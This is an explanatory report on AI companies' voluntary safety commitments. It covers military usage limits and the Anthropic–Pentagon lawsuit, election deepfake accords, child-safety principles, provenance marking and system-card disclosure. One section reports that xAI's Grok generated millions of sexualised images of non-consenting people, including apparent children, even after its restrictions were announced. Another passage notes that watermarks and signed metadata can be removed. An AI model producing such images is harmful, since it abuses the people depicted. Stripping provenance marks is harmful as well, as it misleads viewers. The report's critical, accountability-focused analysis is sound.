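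Outside pressures made a joint slowdown harder. ABC News mentions competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Donald Trump, whose administration did not want to lose its lead over China. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to address safety. That is true of anything a company does alone, but a joint limit on progress would be legally riskier.

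The White House accord followed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the six signatories included all four companies whose leaders had just called for a slowdown. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, describes as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. A company could meet all of these deadlines without slowing the training of its next model.

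## Limits on military and surveillance uses

A company can prohibit customers from using its models for certain purposes without slowing its research. It publishes the ban in a set of principles or a usage policy and repeats it in its contracts. It also needs a way to detect breaches, such as classifiers that scan requests or staff who review suspicious accounts.

A published policy is the weakest of these limits, because the company can rewrite it at any time without anyone's consent. A contract is harder to change but binds only the parties to it. In 2023 OpenAI barred military use of its models, but the Pentagon reportedly had access to them through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and applied its own policies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

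Companies often cannot detect forbidden uses when the customer runs the model on its own secure systems. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes two versions of Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The version for national security agencies only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down the model after delivery. If an analyst had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the company would probably have found out only through a leak.

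### How Google, OpenAI and Meta changed their wording

CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that Google published its list of banned uses in June 2018, days after confirming that it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google never promised to avoid all military work, and BetaNews' *Google says it will continue to work with the military on AI* (2018) covered its plans to continue some of it. OpenAI and Meta began with broader bans.

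| Company | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, revised February 2025 | No weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of banned uses. Promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |
| OpenAI, revised January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses; no weapons development | No using the service to harm people, for example to "develop or use weapons" |
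| Meta, revised November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | The same ban, with exceptions for US agencies and contractors working on national security, and for some allies |

Google's old wording was already open to interpretation. Software that plans supply routes can help an army kill people even if that is not its principal purpose, and no authority keeps a list of accepted norms on surveillance. But on almost any reading, the old wording ruled out a missile guidance system. Under the 2025 text, Google could build one and argue that a human oversees it. Two Google executives defended the change by writing that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

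OpenAI's old rule banned a lot of harmless work, such as writing a maintenance manual for an army truck. The new rule allows such work and still forbids weapons. It is easier to defend but harder to apply because it is unclear, for example, whether a program that ranks possible targets for a human officer counts as a weapon.

Meta kept its ban but exempted some users, so an intelligence tool that breaches the ban in one country may be permitted in another. The company had little power to enforce the ban because anyone can download Llama's weights. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes linked to the country's military, described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, and Meta could do little more than call this unauthorised. The old ban probably deterred mainly American and allied contractors, because their lawyers read licences, and Meta exempted these contractors.

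### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction from its policy for Pentagon work and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its prohibitions on "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". By January 2026 the policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

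Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might one day be critical to national defence. But he said current systems were "simply not reliable enough" and offered to help improve them, which would weaken this objection. He objected to surveillance because of democratic values and gaps in the law. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This objection would become stronger as models improved.

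Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. If so, the two sides were arguing mainly about who would set the limits. The Pentagon wanted to be limited only by the law, while Anthropic wanted a contract that would prohibit these uses even if the law allowed them.

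On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on 26 February.

The next day Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the Pentagon's four-page account of its reasons on 2 March. He described the company as an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March he emailed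 Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, saying, "I think we are very close here".

### What OpenAI signed instead

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump announced the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely match Anthropic's limits.

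The contract itself is looser, allowing "all lawful purposes" and barring the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause has no effect where none of these requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force today, so later changes could not loosen it. But the extract OpenAI published gives a date for only one Pentagon policy, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and The Intercept (2026) reported that neither side would release the full text.

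On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. This directly addresses Amodei's example. Because the addition covers only "deliberate" acts, the Pentagon could still pick up information about Americans while looking for something else.

OpenAI accepted weaker wording than Anthropic had tried to keep, but it has a much better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic, which could not check compliance. OpenAI keeps the model in the cloud, runs its own classifiers and assigns staff with security clearances, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon violates it. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the deal doesn't provide. A drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its radio would need one, but a drone with a working connection could take instructions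 from a data centre. The classifiers and staff therefore matter more than where the model runs.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | A 2010 provision on sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage by any person |
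| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism and gave it no chance to respond first | Balancing the risks of a new technology is the defence secretary's responsibility |
| Practical effect | Strikes down the first designation, the ban on all business with contractors, and orders by eight other agencies to stop using Claude | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it |

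The rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations, but the judges also disagreed about how far to trust the government's fears. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to delivered models, the government then argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Rita Lin, the judge in San Francisco, pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and that the record contained no explanation of why this testing was not enough.

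Two of the three judges in Washington took the danger more seriously. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Hegseth had overreached, and she later dissented.

The black-box argument is partly right, since nobody can yet test a large model thoroughly enough to rule out hidden behaviour. But the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models. The argument therefore applies equally to OpenAI's models, unless the Pentagon has a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. Lin found that the Pentagon's stated reason was largely Anthropic's criticism in the press.

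Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

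### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, but the public has no such power over the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. If every supplier added its own conditions, officers would have to check which software permitted each lawful order. The government's best evidence was Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

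The best reply is that a company that declines to supply a tool decides nothing for the military, which can buy another. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors". Amodei agreed that the choice was the Pentagon's and offered to help it switch. In March, when Lin first blocked the measures, she wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. This reply is weaker if a supplier is hard to replace. If only one model could do an important job, its maker's refusal would in effect set policy.

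The case for Anthropic's side is that a supplier shouldn't have to take part in something it thinks is wrong, and that it may know better than its customer when a product is unsafe. An aircraft maker sets a maximum speed, and few people would call that interference in military decisions. But an air force doesn't have to ask the manufacturer before exceeding the limit in an emergency, and its commanders may reasonably accept a risk that the manufacturer would not.

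Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, states the government's reply well. (AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court.) He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a company supplying a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they may do with it. The terms are indeed vague in some cases. For example, software that searches ten thousand Americans' messages for one terrorist could count as mass surveillance or as an ordinary investigation. Anthropic answers that its limits concern "high-level usage areas" and that it leaves operational decisions to the military. That helps with most operations, but someone still has to decide whether the limits cover the borderline ones.

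If the law on surveillance has fallen behind the technology, as Amodei argues, it is up to Congress to update it. A company's refusal protects the public only as long as its managers choose to maintain it. But a refusal doesn't stop Congress from acting, and may be one of the few protections available until it does.

The government's argument is a good reason to end a contract. It also gives some support to the narrower measure that the appeals court upheld, since the Pentagon could hardly remove Claude from its systems if contractors kept building it into them. But it doesn't justify Hegseth's announcement, which forbade even a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

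### The price of refusing

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In court the company estimated that the government's full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least ten times the value of that agreement. Most of the estimated loss would therefore come from the government's response rather than from losing the agreement itself. Before the ultimatum, a senior official had said of Anthropic, "we are going to make sure they pay a price", as quoted by Scientific American.

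Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high, and Lin's injunction of 26 March prevented much of the damage. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen during the dispute. Even so, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, although the ruling covers only work for the Pentagon.

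Anthropic was also better placed than most suppliers to resist. In April, within weeks of the ban, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. A small company with an ordinary product would have had less to offer and might not have been able to afford two lawsuits.

Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI, because OpenAI took its place within hours. The refusal may have helped produce the stricter surveillance wording that OpenAI negotiated three days later, though OpenAI could have wanted that anyway. Other suppliers now have to consider the appeals court's ruling before they refuse. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually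 unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, a supplier that insists on a limit will risk both its own contract and its sales to every Pentagon contractor that would have used its product in military work.

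## Limits on election deception, sexual images and harm to children

A company's promise about a particular kind of content is unusually easy to test if it specifies what the product will refuse to make, though many of these promises are vaguer. Anyone with an account can ask a public image generator for a fake photograph of a senator stuffing a ballot box, whereas outsiders cannot watch how the military uses Claude.

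### The elections accord of 2024

Technology companies announced the best-known pledge on election fakes, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. It covers convincing AI-generated sound, video and images that misrepresent candidates or election officials, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It excludes written text, such as a chatbot's answer giving the wrong polling date, and models meant mainly for research or for business customers.

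The Munich Security Conference lists 27 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, TikTok and X. They made eight commitments that ran through 2024: to develop ways of marking or identifying AI content, assess their models for the risk of election deception, look for fakes on their platforms, respond to those they found, share methods with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts, and educate voters.

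The accord's wording is weak. Companies promised to be "working toward attaching" machine-readable marks and "seeking to appropriately address" the fakes they detected. The accord does not require them to remove fakes from their platforms or prevent their image generators from making them. Three weeks after the announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran 160 tests on four image generators and got what it considered election disinformation in 41% of them. Three of the generators belonged to signatories (OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI), but none of the results clearly broke the accord.

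A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed what the signatories had documented. According to its review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the signatories had three opportunities to report their progress.

| Opportunity | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Letter from Senator Mark Warner, May 2024 | 85% gave him some information; replies covered 75% of the commitments on average |
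| Update for the accord's website, September 2024 | Fewer than half took part |
| Request from the Brennan Center, December 2024 | 12 of 27 answered |

Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Only six reported every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The reviewers rated each company's account of each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and combined its best ratings from the three opportunities. They excused companies from promises that didn't apply to their products, such as content policies for the chip designer ARM. They also accepted every claim as true. The method appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that "not met" included cases where a company gave no information. Missing reports accounted for 65.5% of the "not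 met" ratings, so that rating is mostly evidence that a company didn't report on a commitment.

Companies had to describe their work in detail to get a good rating. On educating the public, the reviewers rated Google "partly met" for a website update that mentioned support for media literacy in general terms, but "met" for its reply to Senator Warner, which described election information panels and a €25 million investment. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific actions. Even when a company reported substantial progress, the reviewers often could not verify it, because the accord set no common measures and gave outsiders no way to audit the claims.

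### No joint accord for the 2026 elections

When the commitments expired, an article in Just Security urged companies to replace them with something more lasting. No joint successor seems to have followed. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies, including several that had never signed the 2024 accord, such as xAI and Midjourney. In the letter, reproduced in his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), he counted the accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" available. He asked for firmer measures, including a public database of manipulated media that broke a platform's rules. Such a database would let researchers see what a platform had caught, but not what it had missed. In June more than twenty civil society groups were still asking companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the 2024 promises,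 in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026).

Companies published separate plans instead. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic directed voters to information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and prohibited various deceptive uses. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its commitments from the previous election, and xAI had no clear elections policy.

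Separate plans can be more specific than a text that 27 companies have to accept, but they can also be inconsistent. OpenAI's election statement barred "scaled campaign messaging" and suggested that campaigns could use its products in other ways, but its formal policy banned any use for political campaigning. If a tester got ChatGPT to write one leaflet for a candidate, it would be unclear whether the leaflet broke OpenAI's rules.

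By October, Democratic lawmakers were accusing the industry of retreating, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*. Warner said that 25 companies had "hugely failed" to keep their promise to take down or clearly label election fakes, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*. If Warner meant the Munich accord, he overstated the promise, since the companies had not committed outright to do either and the commitments had expired almost two years earlier. But the companies had accepted public praise for the accord, and few voters would have noticed the word "seeking" or the end date.

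### The 2024 promises on sexual images

In September 2024 the White House (2024) announced voluntary commitments against image-based sexual abuse. The term covers intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent, and sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones. Six organisations made promises about AI models or the data used to train them.

| Promise | Who made it |
| --- | --- |
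| To source training data responsibly and safeguard it from abusive images | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| To test models repeatedly during development, so that they do not produce such images | The same, except Common Crawl |
| To remove nude images from training data, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model" | The same, except Common Crawl |

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages for others to use, builds no models, so it made only the promise about data. The announcement also covered other kinds of companies. The payment services Cash App and Square, for example, committed to take a larger part in industry programs for detecting sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish someone's intimate images.

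Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticised the 2023 commitments for imposing essentially the same obligations on companies with very different businesses. They thought the 2024 commitments were better targeted because Meta and Microsoft, for instance, had different obligations that reflected the platforms they run.

The commitments' wording is weaker than their choice of targets. The phrase "when appropriate" lets a company decide that a model's purpose justifies keeping nude images in its training data. Several entries only describe existing practice, such as the statement that Meta "continues to prohibit" the promotion of services that generate abusive images. Google and Meta had image generators, but neither appears among the companies that made promises about models. Stability AI, Midjourney and xAI do not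 appear in the announcement.

### Grok's image editor

xAI did have a rule of its own. Its usage policy barred users from "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and from sexualising children. In late December 2025 X, the social network that xAI owns, made it easy to edit any posted picture with xAI's chatbot, Grok. People replied to women's photographs with requests to put them in a bikini or something more revealing, and Grok posted the results in public, often under the original picture.

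The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted and scaled up the results, so the estimate for children rests on about 100 images. The group did not look at users' requests, so it could not tell how many images were made without the subject's consent. Even if the true total were a tenth of the estimate, xAI's safeguards would have failed to stop about 300,000 sexualised images.

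| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What governments did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 January | Elon Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences | India had demanded a review of Grok's safeguards the day before |
| 9–12 January | Limited image requests to Grok on X to paying users, while the separate Grok app stayed open to others | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X |
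| 14–16 January | Said it had stopped Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothes, and would block such images elsewhere in Grok where they were illegal | California's attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop |
| 26 January | | The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X |
| 3 February | | French police searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider investigation |

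Charging for access reduces the number of people who can make abusive images and makes those who do easier to trace, but it doesn't help the people whose photographs are used. The British government called the change insulting to victims.

To test the later restrictions, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or very similar requests.

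Rival products from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused these requests, which shows that a company could build an image editor that refused them. Of the three companies, only OpenAI had made the 2024 promises about models, which is a reason not to infer too much from who signed which commitments.

xAI's own policy might have failed even if the company had enforced it strictly, because a picture of someone in a bikini is not necessarily pornographic. The company widened its restrictions only after public anger and official action had begun, and it applied some of them only where the images were illegal. In those places the law set the limit, rather than the company's judgment of what its product should do to people who had not agreed to it.

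### Safety by Design for children

The 2023 White House text included a promise to work on "protecting children". Wang and colleagues point out that this could mean stopping a model from generating abuse images or supervising how young children use a chatbot. In April 2024, the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human published much more specific principles, called Safety by Design. Thorn builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human is a network for people who work on technology and society. Their principles cover only sexual abuse and exploitation, and apply to three stages of a model's life.

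1. **Training data.** Developers should find and remove abuse images, and report them to the authorities. They should also keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content, because a model that has learned from both can combine them into something it has never seen.
2. **Release.** Developers should test whether the model can produce abusive material, filter requests and outputs, and assess a model before putting it online. Sites that host other people's models should assess those too.
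3. **Upkeep.** Companies should keep looking for new forms of misuse, remove abusive material from their services, and stop offering or promoting tools that people use to make it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI supported the principles at the launch. xAI did not.

The part about data addresses a known problem. In December 2023 Stanford researchers confirmed more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an index of pictures from the web that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The researchers could check LAION-5B because it was public, but outsiders cannot check the largest companies' private collections.

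The law limits how outsiders can test a model at release. In the United States and many other countries, making a sexual image of a child is a crime even if the purpose is to test a filter. Testers can check whether a model draws adult nudity and whether it draws children in ordinary scenes. If it does both, they can infer that it might combine the two, but they can't lawfully confirm it. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations test for this directly.

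Signatories agreed to report on their progress, and Thorn has published reports on some, including Civitai, a site where people share image models, and Metaphysic, a visual effects company. The reports go through the principles in turn, which makes gaps easier to spot than in a general statement about safety. But the companies supply the information themselves, and Thorn does not have an auditor's access to their systems.

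Figures on abuse reports are also hard to interpret. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the same months of 2024. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, new features for uploading images, or better detection. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had made hundreds of thousands of reports the previous year about material it found in data gathered for AI training. Amazon followed the principles by searching its data and reporting the results, but it did not say where the material came from, so the clearing house could do little to help the children in the pictures.

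### How companies mark AI-generated content

Several of these pledges rely on provenance, meaning information about where a picture or recording came from. Companies mainly provide it through signed metadata and watermarks.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture. The main industry standard, C2PA, protects it with a digital signature:

1. The image generator computes a short code from the picture, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the picture.
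2. It writes a record containing the hash and details such as the name of the tool.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the company holds.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key, computes the hash again and compares the two.

If someone edits the picture without updating the record, the hashes no longer match. Removing the record is much easier. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites delete metadata from uploaded pictures.

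A watermark is part of the picture itself. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 tiny areas slightly lighter or darker, following a secret pattern. A detector with the pattern counts how many areas match. An unmarked picture would match in about 500 by chance, and would almost never reach 700. If the marked picture still matches in 700 areas after someone crops or compresses it, anyone using the detector can be confident that the picture came from that generator.

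If heavier editing leaves the marked picture matching in only 550 areas, a detector set to catch it would also flag about 1 in 1,200 unmarked pictures by chance. A platform that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would then wrongly label more than 80,000 of them. Real systems such as Google's SynthID use more sophisticated patterns, but reducing their false alarms still means missing more fakes.

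Someone can also destroy a watermark by having another model redraw the picture. If the developer has published the image generator's weights, a user may be able to delete the step that adds the watermark. Bernard reports that OpenAI uses both SynthID and C2PA and offers a tool that checks for them, but warns that people can remove both from a file. An unmarked picture might therefore be a genuine photograph, a fake that has lost its mark, or the output of a generator that never added one.

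A promise to disclose the provenance of AI-generated images, video and audio requires nothing of companies that offer no models that generate them, such as Anthropic. Wang and colleagues gave such companies full marks on the 2023 watermarking promise because it did not apply to them.

### The Partnership on AI's case studies

A mark helps viewers only if someone shows it to them in a form they understand. The Partnership on AI's 2023 framework for synthetic media (content that AI has generated or altered) therefore gives separate advice to toolmakers, content creators and distributors. Early supporters included OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok, the BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Supporters agree to contribute case studies on how they applied the framework.

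Two of these concern how to hide someone's identity in a news programme. The BBC replaced interviewees' faces with artificial ones, which kept their expressions visible. CBC decided against using AI to disguise a source, partly out of concern for its audience's trust. Both decisions are defensible, so the framework evidently leaves a lot to the user's judgment. An outsider could check whether each broadcaster had told its viewers what it did, but not whether it had made the choice the framework required.

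Meta's case study describes a label that misled people although the metadata behind it was correct. In 2024 Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to pictures whose metadata showed that AI tools had been used. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later made the label less prominent on pictures that had been edited with AI but not generated by it. That was fairer to photographers, but it made the label easier to miss on a real photograph that someone had altered to deceive.

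The case studies are more informative than most progress reports because they describe difficult decisions and sometimes mistakes. But each organisation chooses its own example, so the case studies cannot show how often an organisation follows the framework.

### Could an outsider check it?

| Pledge | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich elections accord | Whether a company published policies and progress reports | How many fakes it detected, missed or left up |
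| White House promises on sexual images | Whether a product will undress a consenting adult in a test photograph | Training data and the company's own tests |
| xAI's usage policy | The same, and whatever Grok posts in public | Private requests and their results |
| Safety by Design | Whether a company reports progress, and whether its sites offer tools for abuse | Training data, and in most countries whether the model can make illegal images |
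| Watermarks and signed metadata | Whether a new picture carries a mark, and whether a platform displays it | How often the detector is wrong, unless the company lets outsiders use it |
| Partnership on AI's framework | Whether a supporter published a case study | What it did in the cases it did not describe |

Tests of finished products are easy to run, but they show only how a product behaved when tested, and the company can change it the following week. They are also better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Reuters showed with only a few dozen requests that Grok's restrictions did not work, but the refusals by rival products do not prove that a more persistent user would also be refused.

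Provenance is the easiest of these promises to test from start to finish. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches signed metadata, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube indicated to viewers that the video was not real, and they had to click on the description to see the notice. Several of the other platforms belonged to companies that had signed the Munich accord or supported C2PA, but neither required them to show viewers a label every time.

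## Publication, outside audits and board review

Anyone with an account can test whether Grok will make a prohibited image, but outsiders need Anthropic's permission to test a model it uses only internally. For most promises about severe risks, the public has to rely on what companies publish about themselves and on the few outsiders who have more access.

### System cards and risk reports

Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a single model, on the day they release that model. A risk report covers the company's overall risk. In its risk reports, Anthropic explains how its models could cause a catastrophe, how well its protections work, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

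If a model can coach someone through growing a pathogen, its system card might give its scores on biology tests and the share of dangerous requests it refused. In a risk report, Anthropic would also have to discuss how well it protects the model's weights and how often people get around the filters, and then assess the remaining danger.

Anthropic's risk reports are due every three to six months. Each covers the company's models and practices as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report appears on 1 July with a coverage date of 1 June, and Anthropic releases a new model on 2 June. The next report isn't due until 1 January, so the model could be in use for seven months before a risk report covers it. Until then, readers would have the system card, which may be enough for a model that differs little from the previous one. A public model requires a separate analysis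 in the meantime only if it is significantly more capable.

When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it commits either to keep following that description or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. Readers can therefore compare two reports to check what happened to a safeguard. But Anthropic could weaken a monitoring system in February, disclose this in June, and still keep its commitment, as long as it had tried to prevent a significant increase in risk. It must also disclose any roadmap goals it missed and review its decisions between reports to start using riskier models internally.

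Anthropic may redact parts of the public version for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting trade secrets, keeping dangerous details from attackers and protecting privacy. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, it must disclose each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason. Readers know that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed the conclusion. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if the public version misleads. Before July, Anthropic promised the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance. They now get a version with minimal redactions.

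### System cards that came late or not at all

A promise to publish system cards is among the easiest safety promises to check, but in 2025 three of the largest developers released models without system cards.

| Model | Release | System card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's deep research, an agent that writes reports from web sources | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April |
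| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a frontier model. That probably kept the company within the letter of its 2023 promise to the White House, which covered only models more powerful than the industry's best. Google called its March release experimental and said the card would follow when the model became generally available. This is a worse excuse, because the public could already use the model and it had gone straight to the top of a popular chatbot ranking. In August 2025 sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

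Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI within days of Grok 4's release for not publishing a safety report. This is one of the few examples so far of companies' staff "policing each other", as Trump later put it. xAI published a model card six weeks after the release, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

Customers can still use a model card that is published three weeks late. But by then the company has already decided to release the model, and critics can only ask it to reverse that decision.

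### The G7's questionnaire

Companies decide for themselves what goes into a system card, so two cards can be hard to compare. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has tried to fix this with a standard set of questions. In October 2023 it agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with eleven actions such as testing models, reporting their limits and securing their weights. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does research and sets standards for its members, launched a reporting framework for the code.

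The framework is a questionnaire with seven parts, on how a company:

1. identifies and evaluates risks
2. manages those risks and secures its systems
3. reports publicly on its models
4. governs itself and handles incidents
5. marks AI-generated content
6. invests in safety research
7. serves wider human interests

Each company answers questions in its own words, the OECD publishes the answers, and the company is supposed to update them every year. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to take part in the first round, as did several Japanese companies, including Fujitsu and NEC.

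The questionnaire makes it easier to notice when a company has nothing to say on a subject, and it reaches firms that have published no safety framework. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and most of the questions concern methods rather than results. A company can truthfully answer that it red-teams its models before release without disclosing how often the attacks succeeded.

### Who may review Anthropic's reports

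Somebody who has read the unredacted report can tell the public whether the redactions matter. Anthropic's policy has unusually detailed rules for this kind of review. Reviewers must have significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, and should know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Relatives, partners and housemates of Anthropic's staff can't take part. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice.

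These rules do not bar Anthropic from paying its reviewers. The company says it would avoid, for example, teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers might still qualify.

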